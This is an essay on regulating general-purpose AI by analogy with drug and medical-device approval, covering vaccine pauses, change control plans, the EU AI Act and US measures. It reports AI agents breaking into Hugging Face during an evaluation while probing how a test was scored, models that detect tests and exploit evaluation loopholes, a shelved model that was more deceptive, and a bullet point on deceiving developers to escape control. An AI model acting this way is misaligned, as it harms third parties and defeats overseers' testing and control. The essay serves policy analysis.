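### The vaccine pauses of 2021

Stopping a product on early evidence can also injure people. In March 2021 more than a dozen European countries paused AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after doctors reported unusual blood clots with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. On 13 April US agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which used similar technology, because of six such cases among about 6.8 million doses.

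The clots were rare but dangerous. European regulators eventually estimated about 1 case per 100,000 people given the AstraZeneca vaccine. By the end of the ten-day American pause, officials had confirmed 15 cases after nearly 8 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. All 15 patients were women, and three died. The rate was about 7 per million doses among women under 50 and 0.9 per million among older women.

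Age mattered even more to the benefits. In April 2021 the Winton Centre at the University of Cambridge compared the clots that the AstraZeneca vaccine might cause with the intensive-care admissions it would prevent over 16 weeks, at a fairly low level of infection. The figures are per 100,000 people:

| Age | Intensive-care admissions prevented | Serious clots caused |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
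| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the effects of a one-week pause. Delaying vaccination by a week for 100,000 people in their sixties leads to about 0.9 extra intensive-care admissions (14.1 divided by 16) and prevents at most 0.2 clots. For people in their twenties, the same delay leads to 0.05 extra admissions and could prevent 1.1 clots if they receive a different vaccine afterwards. The best response was therefore to stop giving this vaccine to the young and continue giving it to the old, which is roughly what Britain and Germany ended up doing.

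Officials who paused in mid-March did not have this table. A pause makes sense if it produces information that changes who gets the vaccine, and the European and American investigations produced such information. The American pause also gave the authorities time to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, might make these particular clots worse. It did little harm because the Johnson & Johnson vaccine made up less than 5% of US doses and people could get another. In Europe the AstraZeneca vaccine was harder to replace and infections were rising, so pausing it for older people was much harder to defend.

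Both pauses coincided with a loss of public confidence. In YouGov's polls, the share of Germans who considered the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe rose from 40% in February to 55% in March, and in France from 43% to 61%. In Britain, which did not pause, about three-quarters still thought it safe. The share of Americans who considered the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37%, but confidence in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines held up.

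These polls cannot separate the effect of the pauses from that of news about the clots. Hiding the problem would also have been a poor way to protect confidence. In 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested different messages about a vaccine on more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities, while vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing.

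### Software that keeps changing

Unlike a vaccine, medical software can change while officials are investigating it. A company may alter it every month, and a change that improves one thing can damage another. Under the usual US rules, a maker needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement protects patients from careless updates but also discourages companies from fixing known faults.

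In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve planned changes to a medical device in advance, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan lists the intended changes, describes how the company will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

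In an invented example, a program that flags collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays catches 91% of cases and passes 88% of healthy scans. The plan lets the company retrain it on new adult X-rays, provided the new version catches at least 91% of cases on a fixed set of test images and passes at least 85% of healthy scans.

- A retrained version that catches 93% and passes 88% is inside the plan, and the company can release it.
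- A retrained version that catches 94% but passes only 82% fails the test, so the company may not release it under the plan. Among 1,000 scans with 20 collapsed lungs, it would find about 0.6 more cases than the original version and raise about 59 more false alarms.
- A version for children is outside the plan however well it performs, because the FDA authorised retraining for adults only. The company would need new permission.

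Under the plan, the company must state in advance what counts as success, which Doctronic's agreement with Utah does not require. To guard against the kind of drift that led to metal-on-metal hips, Congress also required that a later device that relies on similarity to an earlier one be compared with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one the maker has since altered under its plan.

The program may perform worse when a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating different patients, even if nobody has changed the software. Testing on a fixed set of images cannot detect this, so a plan also needs to include monitoring.

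#### The UK's National Commission

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on problems like this. According to the MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026), commissioners at a March 2026 meeting agreed on the need to consider how to build monitoring into change control plans.

The Commission published its report in September 2026 after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission recommended that new AI models start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation based on their performance. It also recommended monitoring throughout a device's working life, stronger enforcement powers, and a way for the public to look up safety information about a particular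 device, including adverse incidents.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes proposals under which regulators would authorise some changes in advance, manufacturers would report on performance more regularly, and those who broke the law could face fines. The Commission also found that many makers of AI products place their own products in the lowest risk class, so regulators know little about the risks. Contracts would set out what the manufacturer and the hospital must each do, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden after a product arrives.

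The division of responsibility matters because safety depends partly on the users. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, a University of Cambridge programme, argues that a hospital should ask whether its staff are using a system safely for a particular purpose, as well as whether the model is safe.

Early use would take place in hospitals that can show they are ready for AI. This sensibly protects the first patients, but it shares a weakness with drug trials. A system that works in a well-staffed hospital with good data may fail in one that lacks both. The later stages therefore need to include ordinary hospitals before the regulator grants full authorisation.

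The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance on managing changes by December and will consult in 2027 on how to classify AI devices. The MHRA is also using the third phase of its AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox, to test ways of monitoring devices after release. Most of the scheme still has to be designed, including the performance level at which a supervised product would move up a stage or come off the market.

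### The parts of a revisable rule

A rule that officials can revise sensibly has to specify what they will measure, who will report it, what result will trigger a stop, and when the rule will lapse or come up for review.

Officials should measure harm as a rate that they can compare with a baseline. For Vioxx, that meant comparing heart attacks per 1,000 users with the same figure for similar people who did not take the drug. A joint registry can reveal a bad hip implant because it counts successful operations as well as failed ones. Mandatory AI incident reports will be as hard to interpret as voluntary drug reports unless developers also disclose how much people use the product.

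The maker usually has the best data and should have to report it, but it also has the most to lose if the data show harm. Utah's monthly reports from Doctronic have this weakness. The regulator should also have at least one source that the maker doesn't control, such as health records it can search itself.

Officials should choose the trigger before they see the results. Suppose a vaccine's first five million doses would be followed by 10 cases of a certain illness even if the vaccine were harmless. Chance alone can push the count well above 10. The table gives the probability of reaching each possible trigger, assuming that cases occur independently:

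| Stop if cases reach | Probability of stopping a harmless vaccine | Probability of stopping one that doubles the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14% | 93% |
| 17 | 3% | 78% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 53% |

Setting the trigger again means balancing false rejection against false approval, and the right level depends on how much harm stopping the product would do. A low trigger suits a product with good substitutes, and a higher one suits a vaccine in short supply during an epidemic. If officials check the count every week instead of once, it is more likely to reach the trigger by chance, so they need to require stronger evidence of harm at each check. They can also respond more mildly at lower counts, for example by warning doctors at 14 cases and pausing use in the most affected age group at 17.

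When a regulator allows a product on incomplete evidence, the permission should normally expire unless the maker supplies the missing evidence by a set date, so that inaction counts against the maker. Under this rule, Makena's maker would have had to win renewal after the failed trial, and the FDA would not have had to spend years removing the drug.

Restrictions based on a suspicion also need an expiry or review date. Congress did not repeal the 1977 warning on saccharin until December 2000, several years after scientists had recognised that the alarm was false. But automatic expiry is dangerous when the suspected harm is severe and irreversible, because protection could end just because a busy legislature failed to renew it. In those cases a compulsory review is safer, provided the restriction stays in force until officials publish their reasons for keeping, changing or ending it.

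## Setting guardrails for general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs. Its maker has not specified most of these uses in advance. Scholars, legislators and some AI executives have proposed treating the most capable models like new drugs, which companies may sell only after a regulator approves them. Parts of drug regulation work well for AI, but others depend on features of drugs that AI models lack.

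### Proposals for drug-style approval

Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, made an early proposal in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He suggested a single federal agency that would classify algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are. The agency would leave most of them alone and require approval for the most opaque and dangerous. It could also approve a program for one use only, such as driving on motorways, and penalise a company that marketed it for other uses.

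Tutt argued that lawsuits would work too slowly, because victims would struggle to show that an algorithm had made a mistake and to establish whether its programmer, data supplier or user was responsible. He also pointed out that Congress had strengthened drug law only after disasters, and thought it should create an AI agency before the first AI disaster.

One of his sample standards shows how much evidence approval could require. A self-driving car's maker would have to show, with 95% confidence, that the car has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on US road deaths in 2012. By the 3/n rule, that would take about 265 million miles without a fatal accident, though it would be clear what to count.

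*Certified Safe* (2024) contains a more detailed scheme, based on how US regulators certify aircraft. It covers any model whose training will use more than a set amount of computing power:

1. Before training, the company describes the model, predicts its abilities and shows that its safety and security measures are in place. It may not start until the regulator agrees.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the company plans an experiment to test each one.
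3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a permission that sets the conditions of use and the company's duties after release.

The scheme needs a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments for testing them. *Certified Safe* treats both as unsolved problems and recommends work on them before any such law takes effect. Without the list and the experiments, a regulator could delay a model but would have little basis for deciding whether to approve it.

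### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a simple copy of drug approval would fit AI badly. The product is hard to define, nobody knows the probabilities of the worst harms, those harms can spread beyond the user, and many companies help to build and deploy a single AI system. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval, but thought governments could first learn from lighter rules and better tests.

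A company tests a drug in trials for a stated use, and the FDA approves it for that use. Doctors may prescribe it for something else, but they are trained to judge whether the patient is likely to benefit. Nobody makes that judgment for a chatbot's user. A regulator could test a model on a sample of common tasks, but good results at drafting letters are weak evidence of what the model would do for someone planning a cyberattack.

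Developers also release new versions of general-purpose AI models faster than a drug regulator could review them. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug in about ten months, while OpenAI shelved one model in September 2026 and released its successor in November. Change control plans, which the FDA uses for medical software, would only partly solve this problem. They work for a program that reads chest X-rays because the maker can test each version on the same images. An update that makes a general-purpose model better at programming may also make it better at breaking into computers, so a plan would have to limit dangerous abilities as well as errors.

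Many victims of AI have never used it, whereas a drug's side effects fall mostly on the patient, who can read the warnings and refuse the drug. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that criminals' use of AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, although there is little systematic data on how often it happens. Consent and warning labels do not protect these victims. In this respect AI is more like virginiamycin, the antibiotic in animal feed, than like most medicines.

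#### When testing causes the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European officials are looking into this and into agents' attacks on three other firms. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

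Approval before sale, as Tutt proposed, would not have prevented this, because the harm occurred during testing. Drug law has a safeguard for that stage, a 30-day wait before a drug's first trial in people. The authorisation before training in *Certified Safe* would serve a similar purpose. But Hugging Face, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, had not agreed to take part. A regulator who demands more tests of dangerous abilities should therefore also set standards for containing the models during those tests.

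Tests are also becoming less informative. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. In the earlier example of a release decision, where a product had a 20% chance of being harmful, a test that caught 90% of harmful products was worth 58.8. If half of the harmful products behave well whenever they are tested, the test catches only 45%, and its value falls to 31.8. That is still better than immediate release, which was worth 20, but a pass is now much weaker evidence that a product is safe.

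### Recoverable and irreversible harms

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of harm, and no single method suits them all. The most important factors in choosing a method are how often the harm happens and whether anyone can repair it.

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and seriously misleads 1 in 100,000 of them each year, or 10,000 people. A trial with 1,000 users would almost certainly miss the problem, but a first release to a million people would produce about ten cases a year. If someone tracks these cases, the developer can find the fault and correct it for every user within days, which is far easier than recalling a drug from pharmacies. Staged release and monitoring suit harms like this, and a regulator can reasonably compare expected gains and losses.

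These methods fail for a catastrophe that has never happened, such as an epidemic caused by a biological weapon that a model helped someone make. If the probability of such an epidemic were 1% a year, there would be a 90% chance of none in ten years, so a decade without one would prove very little. Liability fails too, since no company could pay for the damage. The case for requiring proof of safety before release is therefore much stronger for this kind of harm.

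That does not make maximin the right rule, because the possible gains, such as cures for diseases, matter too much to meet Gardiner's conditions. It is often better to restrict the dangerous ability and leave the rest of the model available. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, releasing new models with extra safeguards after the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. In effect, the companies accepted the burden of proof and, when they could not meet it, chose a milder remedy than withholding the models.

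| Harm | Can anyone put it right? | Methods that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice about a minor illness | Usually | Staged release, then monitoring of the rate of harm |
| Fake intimate images of a real person | Only partly, because copies spread | A duty to build in safeguards, and liability |
| A break-in during a test | Often, but at the victim's expense | Containment standards before the test, and compulsory incident reports |
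| Help with a biological weapon | No | Approval, or proven safeguards, before release |

Lianos, in *Synthetic futures and competition law*, distinguishes weak irreversibility, where undoing an action has a modest cost, from strong irreversibility, where the cost is insurmountable. How a company releases a model can move a harm from one category to the other. A company can quickly withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. A model may therefore need stricter tests if its developer intends to publish the weights.

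### The dispute over evidence

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but AI leaves less time between the stage when nobody can foresee the harm and the stage when change is difficult.

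In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. He argued that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that demanding a high standard of proof before any regulation favours delay and makes the proof harder to obtain.

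They give several reasons why the existing evidence is biased. Companies hold much of it and publish what suits them. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company never published an account of what had gone wrong. Researchers study easily measured effects, such as openly offensive answers, more than subtle ones. And an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. By the calculation used for Utah's pilots, nine safe flights are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

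Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. This comparison is weaker because by 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas the evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is still mostly indirect. A company's request for more evidence may also be reasonable even if its motive is selfish.

Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by prohibiting a use. Process rules govern how developers do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or assess its risks. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing evidence.

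They list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and partly adopted five more, while the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

One argument for requiring AI developers to document risks is that they otherwise have a reason not to. Lawyers advise engineers to be careful about recording a danger in an email, because a future plaintiff could show it to a jury. A legal duty removes the choice not to keep records, and courts can then compare one developer's precautions with another's.

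Casper and colleagues call the cost of registration practically negligible. That is probably true for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, but it would be less true if the duties also applied to small developers. The US disclosure rule for health records was short-lived, which shows that officials can lose patience with documents whose benefits nobody has measured.

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended more public information about how developers manage risk, evaluation by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting adverse events. They would also let policymakers use a broad range of evidence, including simulations and the history of other industries, so that governments can take a harm seriously before it happens.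 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises what AI researchers agree on, also supports reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence.

Outside researchers also face a legal obstacle. To find out whether a model will help a criminal, they often have to bypass its safeguards, which many developers' terms of service prohibit. In 2024 about 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour that would protect researchers who follow agreed rules from bans and lawsuits.

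Almost everyone in the debate supports rules that produce evidence, so the two sides are closer than they sound. They still disagree about what to do if the evidence about a possible catastrophe remains limited. Governments could narrow this disagreement by deciding in advance which findings would trigger which restrictions. For example, they could decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen may not be sold without tested safeguards. People can agree on this rule even if they disagree about when AI will have this ability.

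### General rules or rules for each use

Consumer groups have generally wanted protections in place before release. In *Sorry in Advance!* (2023), Public Citizen called for a pause in deploying generative AI until the government had put meaningful safeguards in place. Such a pause would apply to all uses, delaying tools that summarise meetings as well as those that give medical advice.

ITIF, the think tank that opposes precaution in AI, takes nearly the opposite view. Its *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023) include regulating sectors instead of technologies, and performance instead of process. On this view, a bank that discriminates against borrowers should face the same penalty whether it used AI or a clerk. This approach conflicts with the process rules that Casper and colleagues want. It works well where officials can observe the result, but not for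 catastrophes, which regulators must prevent before there is any result to measure.

*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also prefers rules for specific applications. It argues that governments designed their risk-management methods for older AI systems, and that these methods are poorly suited to large language models.

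Tutt had anticipated this position. He argued that the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aircraft, and that two agencies could then regulate it inconsistently without learning from each other. A single agency could also hire scarce experts more easily than ten could.

Each side seems right about a different part of the problem. The regulator of a particular use knows what to compare the AI with. A medical regulator can compare an AI diagnosis with a doctor's, and a road regulator can count crashes. But no such regulator is responsible for a model's ability to break into computers, which the model has whatever its customers use it for. That ability needs a general rule for the few developers who build the most capable models.

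### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act combines both approaches. It sorts AI systems by use into four tiers:

- Prohibited uses, such as systems that manipulate people in harmful ways.
- High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The maker must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. For many of these uses, the company assesses its own product.
- Uses that require disclosure, such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine.
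- Everything else, which has almost no new duties.

General-purpose models have separate rules because classifying them by use does not work well. All developers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation, must also evaluate those models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They do not need permission to release a model, so the authorities have to act if they want to stop a sale, as with most chemicals under EU law.

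These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, have the model withdrawn, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can also make commitments a company offers to deal with a systemic risk legally binding, and then close the matter. This could protect people sooner than a long dispute would, but the public may learn less about what went wrong.

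The break-ins are the first serious test of these powers. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that escapes from a laboratory test does not clearly fit either description. Stanciuc reports that by 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and that formal investigations could begin that month. If the exemption covers the break-ins, the EU will have only weak powers over tests done before a model goes on sale, despite its strong powers over models already on sale.

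#### The postponed duties

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems for uses such as hiring and credit must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

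Postponing a rule that nobody knows how to follow is reasonable, but the treatment of existing products is harder to defend. Systems in the first group that are on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards, except for those intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A company can therefore avoid the duties by launching a system before the deadline and making no substantial changes to it. US law made a similar exception for medical devices already on sale in 1976, and makers of metal hip implants were still benefiting from it decades later.

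The same amendment added a ban that shows how a rule can cover general-purpose AI without defining its intended use. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell systems designed to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems not built for this purpose if such material is a foreseeable result and the maker has not taken reasonable and effective precautions. The harm was well documented and the safeguards were known, so legislators could write this rule with some confidence, but they could not yet write an equally clear one for loss of control.

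### US federal measures

The United States has no general law on frontier models. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not impose any licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Another Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework.

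A licence of this kind imposes much of the burden of drug approval without its main advantages. A drug company knows what evidence the FDA wants and can appeal against a refusal. An AI company that does not know the criteria cannot design its tests to meet them, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason. Stern's research on medical devices suggests that published guidance would also shorten the wait for approval.

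On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general), a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

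Outside audits could still correct a weakness seen in Utah, where the company's own physicians judged its product. How well they do so depends largely on who pays the auditors, what they may see and whether they can publish an unfavourable result.

### State laws and incident reports

California and New York have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows much of the advice he had commissioned. Since January 2026, it has applied to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect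 on 1 January 2027, is similar.

Neither law requires state approval before release. Both consist mostly of process rules of the kind Casper and colleagues favour, and their size thresholds exempt small firms. But the laws may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

Both states require developers to report serious incidents, New York within 72 hours and California within 15 days, or 24 hours when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's definition, as enacted, mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody might therefore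 go unreported, even though it could be the best available warning of something worse.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is better on this point, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office will also receive incident reports about products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

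Reports are most useful if someone finds out why the incident happened. After the July break-in, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to carry out these investigations or at least review them. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

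The July case supports the proposal. OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test. METR investigated in August and found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. That changes the remedy, because protecting the answers better would not stop agents from looking for the scoring method. Regulators will also need to know how many tests companies run and how much access the agents have, as a baseline like the one needed for reports of drug side effects.

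### Restraint by companies

Companies can hold back a model without a law requiring it. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks it was authorised to do. A premarket test should stop the release of a model that fails it, and OpenAI's tests did so faster than a regulator probably could have. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, so outsiders know much less about how close its released models came to failing than about the model it rejected.

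On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

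The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by two to three days. It is plausible that a six-week delay gains only a few days, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate is rough because it comes from a model of AI progress that nobody can test in advance.

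The estimate also measures only one benefit. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft or a break-in even if the pause barely delays dangerous capabilities. But a pause by one company gives society little extra time to prepare, and that company alone bears the burden. A rule that bound all the leading developers would gain more time for each week of delay and would not put the most cautious company at a disadvantage. It would also delay useful products from every developer, so a government would need better evidence for it than a company needs for its own pause.
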